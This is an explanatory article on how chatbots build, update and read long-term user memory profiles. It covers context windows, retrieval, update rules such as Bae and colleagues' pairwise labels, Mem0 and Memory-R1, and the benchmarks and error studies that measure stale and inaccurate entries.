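# Long-term user memory in chatbots: how personal profiles are written, updated and go out of date

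## How a chatbot carries knowledge of a person between conversations

Long-term user memory is the set of techniques that let a chatbot use what a person said in earlier conversations. For example, if a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the chatbot can suggest a menu without meat in June. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) all have some form of this memory. Each uses a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The product keeps notes about each user outside the model and adds them to the model's input when a new conversation starts. Much of the research is about keeping these notes accurate, since people move house, recover from illnesses and change their minds, but a note stays the same until something revises it.

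One conversation from start to finish is a *session*. Days or weeks may pass before the next.

### Why the model starts from nothing

Training a language model sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three things that people tend to lump together as "memory". Parametric memory is what training left in the weights. Contextual memory is the text in the model's current input. External memory is whatever the product stores outside the model, such as logs and user profiles, and copies into the input when it seems useful. A chatbot can mention a detail from an earlier conversation because the product stored it and copied it into the input. Months of chatting may add a great deal to the external store, but they don't change the weights, which stay fixed after training. A company may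 later use old chats to train a new model, but that is a separate process. Lin uses the distinction to argue against two opposite beliefs, that the model learns from every chat and that it remembers nothing at all.

The *context window* is the limited amount of text a language model can read at once. When the model writes a reply, the window is its only source of information about this particular user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that "every inference call begins from scratch", and this is true even within a single session. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, tells them to resend the whole conversation with each new message, because by default the interface keeps no record of it. (A feature in beta testing stores the conversation on the server, but only until five minutes after the last request.) According to the guide, programmers may also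 write the model's earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from these as it would from real ones. The model seems to remember earlier messages because it rereads them, so it can't recall any that are missing from the window.

### Three ways to supply the past

The simplest method is the *full history*, in which the product joins the transcripts of all earlier sessions in order and puts them before the new message. Research papers often call this raw history concatenation. It leaves out nothing from those sessions, and *Agent Memory* (2026) treats it as the natural baseline for more sophisticated methods.

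The best-known limit of a context window is its size, though windows have grown considerably. Engineers measure them in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for the company's current models. Someone who exchanges 2,000 words a day with a chatbot would need about a year to fill it. For an ordinary user, processing demands and accuracy may therefore become problems before space does. The work of processing the input grows with the square of its length, according to *Agent Memory*, and models routinely miss facts in the middle of a long text. Anthropic likewise warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count rises, an effect it calls "context rot".

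*Retrieval* means searching stored text for the pieces most similar to the current message and giving only those to the model. The software first cuts the old transcripts into pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the new message the same way and puts the handful of pieces with the closest lists into the context window. This preserves the user's original wording and keeps the input short, but it can miss a piece that matters a lot without resembling the message.

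A *profile* is the summarised notes a system keeps about one user, written as separate sentences, fields or running prose. Each statement in it, such as "has a dog", is an *entry*. A profile is short enough for the model to read every time, and the user can read and correct it. But something, usually another language model, has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask next.

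Products combine retrieval with stored profiles. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can retrieve information by searching past chats when a user asks what they discussed about a subject. It also keeps a profile, in the form of a list of saved topics that it carries into new chats.

### Writing, updating and reading a profile

*Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (Bae et al., 2022) gives a compact form for the cycle that a profile goes through repeatedly. Let *M* be the entries in the profile when a session begins and *D* the transcript of that session.

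1. **Write.** When the session ends, a model summarises *D* into a set of new statements, *S*.
2. **Update.** The system combines *M* and *S* into the next profile, *M′*. The procedure that decides what happens to old entries at this point is the *update rule*.
3. **Read.** In the next session, the model produces each reply from the conversation so far together with *M′*.

Suppose the memory *M* contains "Haven't got COVID tested yet" and the latest session adds "Just got positive results from COVID test". A system that keeps both will start the next session with two contradictory statements, and the chatbot may well ask whether the user has booked a test.

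The timing of memory updates varies between products. An older version of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still have, rewrites one summary every 24 hours. Since August 2026, the standard version has saved topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user moves a deadline in one chat, the next chat therefore already has the new date.

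One of the two ways a chatbot can read a stored profile is to include all of it in every prompt, the text sent to the model. The older Claude memory does this by adding its summary to every new standalone chat. The model then cannot miss an entry because of a poor search. However, it also receives irrelevant entries, such as the user's job when the question is about pasta, and a wrong entry is present for every reply.

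The other form gives the model only selected entries. Bae and colleagues' system scores the entries against the current conversation and passes on the few that score highest. This works better when separate facts are stored as separate entries. In an example from *QUMem* (2026), a programmer says in one conversation that she prefers concise code and that the current project must stay compatible with Python 3.9. The preference may apply to future work, while the version requirement ends with the project. If the system stores both in one entry, it can't retrieve the preference without the version requirement.

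Selection can also leave out the entry that matters most. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has a headache and asks about taking ibuprofen. The store contains a friend's good experience with ibuprofen, a general recommendation of common painkillers for headaches, and a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. The warning ranks lowest because it resembles the question less closely than the other two entries do, so the model may answer without it.

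### Where the problem came from

Most of this research goes back to a dataset called Multi-Session Chat, which Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) introduced in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*. They noted that leading chatbots of the time, such as BlenderBot, read only 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. They paid crowdworkers to chat over as many as five short sessions, pretending that hours or days had passed between them, and had other workers summarize the important points of each session. They then trained versions of BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to use the earlier dialogue, retrieved parts of it, or summaries. One measure was perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the words people actually wrote, so lower is better. On the opening messages of the fifth session, perplexity was 10.46 with no history, 7.94 with the earlier dialogue and 7.81 with model-written summaries. History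 clearly helped, but the small advantage of summaries is harder to interpret because the earlier dialogue was too long even for an enlarged window of 1,024 tokens for 80% of replies in the fourth session, whereas summaries written by people fit. After each message, the system either added a sentence to its memory or added nothing, so it could not remove anything it had stored.

Bae and colleagues, at the Korean company NAVER, objected that information in Multi-Session Chat stays fixed once stored, so a sore throat from the first session is still on record in the fifth. They took Korean conversations between a bot and its users about health, sleep, meals, family and pets, where many facts go out of date within weeks, and extended them to five sessions with an imagined gap of one to two weeks between sessions. Their system used NAVER's HyperCLOVA model with 6.9 billion parameters. After each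 session, it compared old entries with new ones and dropped those that no longer held. People who chatted with it rated its memory higher than that of a version that only added entries, and the difference grew in the fourth and fifth sessions. Xu, Gou and colleagues, in *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory*, published the same year, also set out to continuously update what a bot remembers about a person.

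### Stale entries and inaccurate entries

The sore throat is a *stale entry*, one that was true when the system wrote it but no longer is. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an article on ChatGPT's memory, gives a more recent example. A user asks for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, flies home, and later gets Singapore restaurants when asking for takeaway.

An *inaccurate entry* is wrong from the moment the system writes it. In a constructed example from *RGMem* (2025), a user books a flight to London, asks about hotels there, buys a theatre ticket and plans a visit to the British Museum. The model that summarises the conversation records all this correctly but adds that the user wants a romantic weekend in Paris.

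Stale entries and unsupported entries need different repairs. An update rule can use a passing date or a remark in a later session to detect a stale entry. But the user may never say anything that contradicts an unsupported entry like the Paris one. The evidence against it is in the original transcript, so a system that keeps only the profile cannot check it. Ha and colleagues point out that once an unsupported statement is in memory, a system can retrieve it and build on it repeatedly.

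### Model judges and invented users

Finding such errors means comparing thousands of entries or answers with what people said. Researchers mostly do this with a *model judge*, a language model that grades another system's output. The judge takes the output, a reference such as a correct answer or the transcript, and a marking scheme, and returns a grade.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to grade 2,050 profile entries from real ChatGPT accounts. GPT-4o graded how well the user's own words supported each entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). One participant had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT had stored "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o graded as weakly supported. This seems fair, because the person may well like Nirvana but the request doesn't establish it.

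To check GPT-4o's grades, two of the researchers graded 50 of the entries themselves and agreed with it 93.7% of the time on average. In a similar check on whether entries contained personal data as European privacy law defines it, agreement with GPT-4o was 74%, while the human graders agreed with each other 88% of the time. Because a model can grade noticeably worse on one question than on another, people need to check its grades for each new task.

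Few studies of chatbot memory use data from real users. Companies own the chat logs, and Xu, Szlam and Weston thought a public release was implausible because of privacy concerns. Dash and colleagues got their data only because 80 people used their right under European law to request a copy of their ChatGPT history and then donated it. Most tests instead have a crowdworker or a language model play an invented user based on a list of facts.

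An advantage of testing with an invented character is that the tester knows what is true of the character and can plant misleading details. In *HaluMem* (2025), the assistant mentions things that the user never confirms, and the test counts how often the memory system correctly leaves them out. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests five abilities: extracting information, combining it across sessions, reasoning about time, handling facts that have changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

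The drawback is that the characters have little life outside the conversations. In Multi-Session Chat, a different worker might play a character from one session to the next, and the days between sessions were imaginary. The dataset is still in use. *AgentMemBench* (August 2026) draws on 50 of its conversations, and *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (September 2026) pairs it with GapChat, a dataset that simulates events in the speakers' lives over gaps of minutes to years. Even in GapChat, someone has to invent each change. A chatbot that scores well on such characters may not do as well with a real person who moves to another city and never mentions it.

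Conversations in Multi-Session Chat averaged 1,614 tokens across all their sessions, far too long for a model with a 128-token window. A million-token window can hold about six hundred of them. In 2021 a chatbot needed some kind of summary or search to use anything beyond its most recent messages. Developers today can often supply the full transcripts, so they have to decide when a short, revised profile serves a person better than the full record and when it misleads.

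## Turning a conversation into profile entries

When a model turns a conversation into profile entries, it leaves out most of the conversation. If the system keeps only the profile, no later step can recover the rest.

### What the model reads and what it keeps

The input is usually the transcript of one session, including the chatbot's messages. The model needs these messages to understand replies such as "yes, the second one", but it may also record statements from them that the user never made. Some systems use more than conversations, including the memory in *Mem-PAL* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for assistants that also see logs from the user's devices, such as web pages visited, messages sent and memos.

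A model can learn what to keep from summaries written by people. For *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations*, Bae and colleagues asked annotators to summarise 600 sessions of more than 15 turns, each in a few sentences that might help to continue the next conversation. They trained HyperCLOVA on these summaries and used it to draft summaries of other sessions. Annotators then added what the drafts had missed and corrected the errors, which produced more training data with much less work. In the finished dataset, sessions averaged 20.9 turns and summaries averaged 2.88 sentences of about five Korean words each. The model learned what these annotators thought worth remembering from chats about health, sleep and meals, so its choices may not suit a coding assistant.

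Other systems describe the task in a prompt, and the number of entries required varies widely. The prompt in *Belief Memory* (2026) requires 14 to 20 entries from any session with enough material and prioritises facts that could answer later test questions. Such a quota may help in a test, but in everyday use it could lead a model to store trivia. Dash and colleagues summarise OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT as keeping what will be useful across conversations and leaving out trivial, short-lived or sensitive details unless the user asks.

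A model can also wait for more information before writing an entry. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, MemReader-4B, to choose among four actions as each message arrives. It can write an entry, hold incomplete information until later messages complete it, search older entries to find out who a word like "she" refers to, or ignore the message.

### Linking a summary to the original words

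*In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called Reflective Memory Management. When a session ends, a language model divides it by topic, writes a short summary of each topic and lists the numbers of the turns it drew on. The system stores each summary with those turns. Later it searches the summaries and gives the chatbot the matching ones along with the original words.

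In the prompt's worked example, someone says of the gym, "I usually just lift weights there". This is summarized as the person usually lifting weights rather than using a treadmill, with a link to turn 3 so readers can check it. These links can be incomplete. In another summary from the same example, one speaker is said to live in New England, with a link to turn 4, where that speaker describes fog and rain. But "New England" appears only in turn 3, in a question from the other person.

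Conversations are summarised by topic because a single turn may contain only half a story, while a whole session may contain several unrelated ones. On 100 questions from the LongMemEval test, Tan and colleagues found that retrieving whole sessions worked better than retrieving single turns. Topic summaries did nearly as well as choosing the better of the two for each question. But summarising accounted for little of the full system's gain. With Gemini 1.5 Flash writing the answers, it raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 58.8% to 59.6%, while the full system reached 61.2% with the same search model and 70.4% with a stronger one.

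### What each format can hold

Suppose a user writes, "I've given up running because of my knee, so I'm swimming until it heals." Four common formats might store this as follows.

| Format | Possible content | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Free sentences | "Has given up running because of her knee." "Is swimming until her knee heals." | The system may retrieve one sentence without the other |
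| Fixed fields | Sport: swimming | No place for the reason or the time limit |
| Running prose | "She used to run, but her knee has made her switch to swimming for now." | Changing one fact means rewriting the passage |
| Graph of linked facts | knee trouble → caused → stopped running → followed by → swimming | "Until it heals" needs its own type of link |

Bae and colleagues chose free-form sentences because these can cover any subject and people can read them. Software can more easily find and overwrite a fixed field, such as the user's name, but the designer has to anticipate everything worth storing.

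LangChain's *How to Manage User Profiles*, a guide to the developer toolkit LangMem, shows how a profile can misrepresent a user. In its example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fills in three fields (name, language and time zone). After "I'm Alice from California", the model sets the time zone to that of Los Angeles, although Alice could have grown up in California and moved to London. After "I speak Spanish too!", it sets the language to Spanish. The word "too" implies that she speaks at least one other language, but the field holds only one value. A chatbot that reads this profile might start writing to her in Spanish.

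Huang and colleagues' system combines three formats. It keeps a paragraph for each of several fixed aspects of life, such as work and family. It connects device logs in a graph with "caused by" and "follows" links. For each topic in a conversation, it fills in fields for what the user needed, which solutions the assistant offered and how the user responded.

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) compared several formats on invented data, with GPT-4.1 mini running the memory systems. StructMem, which builds a graph, did well on rules with conditions and on chains of connected facts. It did badly when a question required several separate preferences, as when someone who wears fedoras, beanies and bucket hats asks which hats to pack. Mem0, which stores short separate facts, showed the opposite pattern. Storing conversations word for word worked best on the conditional rules, because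 the condition could not be lost in a summary, but search did poorly at bringing scattered facts together. The systems also differ in other ways, so format may not explain all of these results.

### When the system writes

The simplest case is when the user says "remember that I'm allergic to nuts". The user knows about the entry and has more or less dictated it. But few people do this often. In Dash and colleagues' data, only 25 of 80 ChatGPT users had ever asked for a change to their memory.

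A system can also write profile entries during the conversation without being asked. The information is then available to other chats immediately, but the user may qualify it two messages later. Writing at the end of the session, as Bae and Tan's teams do, lets the model read the whole exchange first, but chats often have no clear end. Tan and colleagues suggest treating inactivity, the user's confirmation or the start of a new thread as the end of a session. Until the session ends, the profile contains nothing from it.

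A background process can write profile entries without making the user wait. LangMem consolidates its entries this way, according to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The older Claude memory's daily summary works similarly. A background process can look at several conversations together, but the profile doesn't reflect them until the process runs.

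### How entries go wrong

The most basic error is omission. A summary may leave out a fact or lose the detail that made it important. Garg and colleagues give the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts", which a model might shorten to "allergic to peanuts". In one of their tests, an invented character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system recorded the hobby and that Thorne tracks his motivation, but not the threshold, so the chatbot had to guess when asked whether he would start building at 5 out of 10.

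Using a stronger model in the memory system generally didn't help, and sometimes made results worse because the entries became too wordy. Garg and colleagues designed their data to cause failures, so their results don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

A second error is to record something temporary as if it were permanent. *PAIR* (2026) describes people who used a companion chatbot over several days. One found that it treated occasional activities, mentioned during setup, as regular habits, and another found that it treated an event from three days earlier as current. A passing mood can also be recorded as a lasting trait. Dash and colleagues quote a ChatGPT entry that describes a user as having a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions. Without the date and the original words, a reader can't tell whether the user had felt that way for years or had just come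 out of a bad interview.

The model can also attribute someone else's situation to the user. If a man asks which painkillers are safe with his sister's blood pressure tablets, the profile may say that he takes the tablets himself. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports a similar error with photos. Its system inferred that a user had a personal connection to a horse, perhaps as an owner or frequent rider, but the person in the picture was the user's daughter. Both errors come from assuming that whatever appears in someone's account is about that person. Text written by other people, for instance in an uploaded document, can also end up in a profile.

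Other entries are reasonable guesses. A ChatGPT user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. This is probably right, but the entry doesn't show that it is a guess. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), which uses real conversations, found that models can overgeneralise from limited evidence, and recommends verifying inferred attributes before treating them as reliable memories. *Belief Memory* offers a partial remedy by storing each entry with a probability and a reference to the conversation, but this helps only if the model's probabilities are roughly right.

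A chatbot's own suggestions can also become false entries. Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of invented histories in which an assistant makes a proposal, such as declining all future sales pitches. The user accepts in one version and moves on without answering in the other. They gave these histories to two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, running on Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash. When the assistants stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination of assistant and model. An assistant that reads such an entry weeks later may turn away a salesperson without asking the user.

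This could happen often in real conversations. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals.

### What ChatGPT wrote about 80 people

The histories donated to Dash and colleagues show how often some of these errors occur in a commercial product. Of the 80 donors, 65 had at least one memory entry. ChatGPT had written 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations, about one for every eleven messages users sent in those conversations.

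The researchers searched the users' messages for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "save" to find out who had initiated the entries. They found an explicit request behind 84 entries (4%) and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. The search may have missed some requests, because the expressions they list are English and 48 of the 80 people lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if it missed as many as it found, ChatGPT still wrote more than nine in ten entries unprompted.

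GPT-4o labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. Nearly three quarters of these entries were classed as "desires", which include ordinary preferences and goals, so much of the information was not especially intimate. Emotions appeared in 14% of these entries. But some entries were clearly sensitive. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, despite the policy of leaving such details out unless the user asks.

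The paper also describes 84% of the entries as directly grounded in what users said. This figure measures how much of an entry's wording also appears in the user's history. The overlap was 47% when entries were compared with only the message that triggered them. Word overlap is weak evidence of accuracy, since a long history will contain most everyday words. The history also included earlier memory entries, so ChatGPT's own wording could count as support for later entries.

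The grades that GPT-4o gave for how well the conversations supported each entry are more informative:

- 77% stated or paraphrased what the user had said.
- 14% followed from it by inference.
- 5% had weak support.
- 4% had no support, or the conversation contradicted them.

The last two groups total about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person with a profile. Some of these may still be true, because GPT-4o couldn't see the files users uploaded. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored the user's name, presumably from the file.

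An entry can be well supported by the conversation and still not be worth storing. GPT-4o gave its top grade to an entry about a user who had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House" in some kind of political model. That detail would probably be useful in few later conversations.

### Measuring the writing step separately

A chatbot may give a wrong answer because of an error in writing the memory, updating it, searching it or producing the answer. Chen and colleagues traced 46% of the errors with LangMem to the writing step, 28% with Mem0 and 5% with A-Mem, where most failures came from the search. Tracing errors is difficult to automate. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) identified the faulty operation in 160 failures by hand, then tested whether a model could do the same. The better version of their method, using GPT-5.4, found the right operation in 46% of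 cases.

*HaluMem* avoids much of this investigation by checking the entries straight after each session. Its main version has 20 invented users, about 15,000 facts that a system should record and 3,467 questions. GPT-4o compares the entries with the list of facts, checks whether the system has revised old entries correctly, and grades the final answers. The table gives results, in per cent, for four systems from the original study and one later system. "Distractors ignored" is the share of the assistant's unconfirmed statements that the system correctly left out.

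| System | Facts recorded | Accuracy of entries | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 35.3 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 53.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| MemReader-4B (April 2026) | 96.6 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 94.6 | 57.0 |

Of the original four systems, those that recorded more facts generally answered more questions correctly. Most failed updates were omissions, largely because a system can't revise an entry it never wrote. MemOS did best, but it wrote almost 72,000 entries, nearly five times the number of facts on the list, and recorded more than half of the distractors. Some of the researchers behind HaluMem work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS.

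*HaluMem*'s results give little support to its warning that graphs make a memory system more prone to errors. A version of Mem0 with a graph recorded 43.3% of the facts with 61.9% accuracy, almost the same as the version without one. Irrelevant conversation made a much bigger difference. When the researchers added enough to bring each history to about a million tokens, the share of facts recorded fell to 3.2% for Mem0 and rose to 81.9% for MemOS.

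Later systems have improved on several of these figures. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports a system that recorded 56.7% of the facts and made 46.8% of the updates correctly, but still missed 48.6% of the updates. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a system called MOSAIC recorded 83.9% of the facts, had 72.0% accuracy and answered 73.1% of questions correctly.

MemReader-4B, also from MemTensor, recorded nearly everything it should have, but it ignored only about a fifth of the distractors and its answers were worse than those of MemOS. (The table in *MemReader* marks a low distractor score as good, but its figures for the older systems match HaluMem's, where a high score is good.) The comparison of answers isn't quite fair, because Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write and grade MemReader-4B's answers, whereas the MemOS figure matches the one HaluMem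 obtained with GPT-4o.

A fairer comparison is with Kang and colleagues' smaller model, MemReader-0.6B, tested under the same conditions. It recorded fewer facts (88.4%) but ignored more distractors (33.8%), and 59.5% of the answers were correct. The difference in correct answers is small and may have other causes, but it is what one would expect if unconfirmed statements in a profile cancel out some of the benefit of recording more facts.

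## Update rules that compare new entries with old ones

If a user says "my cold is better", an old entry about the cold goes out of date, but one about the user's dog stays true. A system can find the affected entries by comparing each new entry with each old one. Bae and colleagues published a complete rule for doing this in 2022, and several later systems use similar operations with far fewer comparisons.

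### Comparing every pair

After a model summarises the session, the rule pairs every old entry with every new one. A small language model then gives each pair one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | What should stay | Example (old / new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | The old entry already contains the new information | The old entry | "Goes hiking every weekend" / "Goes hiking" |
| REPLACE | The entries conflict, or the new one contains the old one and adds to it | The new entry | "Doesn't have any particular health issues" / "Had back surgery" |
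| APPEND | Neither entry affects the other | Both | "Has a dog" / "The dog likes carrots" |
| DELETE | The new entry reports the end of something that no longer matters | Neither | "Takes pain relievers for a migraine" / "Migraine is gone" |

Bae and colleagues use DELETE to drop the subject altogether, including a true entry such as "Migraine is gone", because a chatbot that reads about a migraine may bring it up again, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

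One entry can receive different labels in different pairs, so the rule needs a fixed order of removals:

1. Remove every old entry that has a REPLACE or DELETE label in any of its pairs.
2. Mark for removal every new entry that has a DELETE label in any of its pairs.
3. Look at the old entries that are left. If one of them has a PASS label with a new entry, mark that new entry for removal too.
4. Remove the marked new entries and join what remains of both lists.

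The order of removing old entries and checking for duplicates matters when an old entry contains two facts. Suppose the profile contains "Lives in Busan with her son" and the new entries are "Lives with her son" (PASS) and "Has moved to Seoul" (REPLACE). The rule removes the Busan entry first, so no old entry covers "Lives with her son" and the new statement stays. If the system checked for duplicates first, it would discard "Lives with her son" and then remove the only other entry that mentioned him.

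Here is the whole procedure for a user with three old entries (rows) and three new ones (columns).

| | "The cold is better" | "Went to the hospital" | "Has a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has a cold and takes medicine" | DELETE | APPEND | APPEND |
| "Plans to see a doctor" | APPEND | REPLACE | APPEND |
| "Has a dog" | APPEND | APPEND | PASS |

After nine comparisons, the DELETE label removes the old entry about the cold and marks "The cold is better" for removal. The REPLACE label removes the plan to see a doctor. Only the old entry about the dog is left, and its PASS label removes the new duplicate. The next profile contains "Has a dog" and "Went to the hospital".

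Both statements are true and every label is correct, but nothing in the profile now shows that there was a cold, the likely reason for the hospital visit. Two weeks later, the chatbot may ask about the visit as if it had been for something serious.

### Why logic is not enough

Annotators labelled 2,749 pairs of Korean sentences to train and test the labelling model. Three people judged each pair, and a label counted if at least two chose it. Of the labels, 44.6% were APPEND, 37.0% REPLACE, 13.3% PASS and 5.1% DELETE. A long profile would probably produce a much larger share of APPEND labels, because most facts about a person are largely unrelated. In the example above, six of the nine pairs are APPEND.

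The task resembles natural language inference, the standard task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the old entry implies the new one, the label is PASS. If the new entry implies or contradicts the old one, it is REPLACE. If neither implies or contradicts the other, it is APPEND. Bae and colleagues trained a T5 model with 822 million parameters only on Korean inference data and tested it on 300 of the labelled pairs. It got 71.5% right, and 84.1% after further training on pairs that people had labelled for this task. An individual annotator agreed with the majority label about 87.5% of the time, so the better model was not far below human performance.

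Inference has no counterpart to DELETE, but this explains at most 5.1 points of the 12.6-point difference. Much of the rest seems to come from ordinary expectations about how events unfold. "Went to the hospital" does not contradict "planning to see a doctor", since someone can do one and still intend to do the other, but most people would assume that the visit fulfilled the plan and would drop the plan from their notes. A model trained only on the labelled pairs reached 83.7%, so training on inference data as well added very little.

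A wrong label does less damage to the profile than these figures might suggest, because another pair may already have removed the same entry. Bae and colleagues also compared the finished profiles with annotators' profiles. The inference-only model had an F1 score of 84.6 and the further-trained one 88.7. F1 combines the share of kept entries that were right with the share of right entries that the system kept.

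### What a pair of sentences cannot show

Some pairs fit none of the four labels. If the profile contains "Back hurts but hasn't seen a doctor yet" and the new entry is "Receiving physiotherapy at the hospital", keeping both produces a contradiction, while keeping only the new one loses the information about back pain. It is best to combine them in a new sentence. About 1.1% of the collected pairs needed this, and the researchers excluded them because writing such sentences would have required another model.

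Old entries can also depend on each other. In one example from the research, a user has gastroenteritis and their doctor has banned alcohol, meat and flour. When the illness passes, the ban should go too. But "gastroenteritis is gone" and "the doctor banned alcohol, meat and flour" look unrelated, so the rule may keep the ban permanently. Writing the reason into the entry ("no alcohol, meat or flour because of gastroenteritis") would solve this case, though not every dependency fits into one sentence.

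Temporary changes cause a similar problem. One pair, "Living alone" and "Being with daughter for a while", is labelled REPLACE. This is sensible during the visit, but afterwards the profile no longer records that the person lives alone, and she may see no reason to mention it again.

### Comparing with a few similar entries

An update compares every old entry with every new one, so 200 old entries and 10 new ones require 2,000 comparisons. Each comparison took about 80 milliseconds on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, so that update would take 160 seconds. Profiles in Bae and colleagues' data averaged only 3.4 entries, so a typical update there takes less than a second. Faster hardware and parallel processing would shorten these times, but the number of comparisons would still grow with every entry the system keeps.

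Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, avoid most of these comparisons by searching first. Mem0 is a memory system that developers can add to their own chatbots. The original version works as follows:

1. After each exchange, GPT-4o mini reads the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a summary of the conversation so far. It extracts the facts worth keeping.
2. For each fact, a search finds the ten most similar entries in the store.
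3. GPT-4o mini reads the fact with those ten entries and chooses an operation. ADD stores the fact as a new entry, UPDATE enriches an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.
4. The system carries out the operation.

The model makes one decision for each new fact, whether the store contains 200 entries or 20,000. But it compares the fact with only ten old entries, so it can't correct any other entry that the fact makes false.

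DELETE means something different here than in Bae and colleagues' rule. It applies to contradictions, which they would label REPLACE, and the published algorithm removes the old entry without storing the new fact. Followed literally, the algorithm would leave no city in a profile that says "lives in New York" after the user announces a move to San Francisco. A working system can avoid this by issuing a DELETE and then an ADD. The paper's text describes UPDATE as adding complementary information, but the algorithm replaces the old entry with the new fact whenever the new fact contains more information, so any detail that appeared only in the old entry is lost.

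Tan and colleagues' Reflective Memory Management system also searches for similar entries first, but the model can then only add a new topic summary or merge it with an existing one. Merging suits cases like the back pain and the physiotherapy, where the best entry combines old and new information. The model cannot remove an entry, so a migraine that has gone stays on record unless a merged summary happens to leave it out.

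*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts such fixed choices with systems like A-Mem, in which a model freely rewrites related notes. It notes that each extra model call adds delay and cost. This also applies to Mem0 and Reflective Memory Management. Searching first reduces the number of comparisons, but each decision now requires a larger model to read several entries at once.

### Learning which operation to choose

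A model that receives only written instructions can choose the wrong update in simple cases. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) gives an example from LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with questions about their content. A speaker named Andrew adopts a dog, Buddy, and later another, Scout. The untrained memory manager treated the second adoption as contradicting the first. It deleted the entries about adopting Buddy and about their walks together, then added one about Scout, so the memory recorded only one of Andrew's two dogs.

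In the other example, which could matter more, Joanna's profile lists allergies to most reptiles and to animals with fur, and records that she finds turtles peaceful. She then says that she would get two turtles if she weren't allergic, and that she has learned she is also allergic to cockroaches. The untrained manager deleted the old allergy entry and her liking for turtles, and stored only that she is allergic to turtles and cockroaches. A chatbot using this profile might suggest that she get a cat, because her allergy to animals with fur is no longer recorded.

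Memory-R1 trains a model, called the memory manager, to choose better operations through reinforcement learning, which tries different actions and makes the successful ones more likely. The manager receives a new fact and the similar old entries, chooses one of Mem0's four operations and writes the new text. A separate answering model, which stays fixed at this stage, then uses the changed memory to answer a question. The manager gets a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the correct operation.

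In the more successful version of the training, the manager makes several attempts from the same starting point. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts lead to a correct answer, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The two successful attempts score +1 and the others −1, and training makes choices like the successful ones more likely. Yan and colleagues used only 152 questions, and they trained the answering model in a similar way.

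On the test questions from LoCoMo, a model judge gave the trained system 62.7 points out of 100 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 45.7 for Mem0 on the same model. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of this gain, since a version trained only to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 58.8. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the two kinds of training were almost equal, at 61.5 for reinforcement learning and 61.1 for imitation. Training a small model for the job clearly helped, but how much reinforcement learning improved on imitation depended on the model.

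The trained manager can still write poor entries. In the paper's example of a successful update, the new entry says Joanna is "allergic to most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", although cockroaches are insects. The reward also depends on which questions the training set contains. If no question covers Buddy's walks, the manager can delete the entry about them without losing any reward. Tests based on known changes can also miss needless deletions. *HaluMem* classifies updates as correct, wrong or missed only in sessions where the profile should have changed, so a needless deletion in another session does not count.

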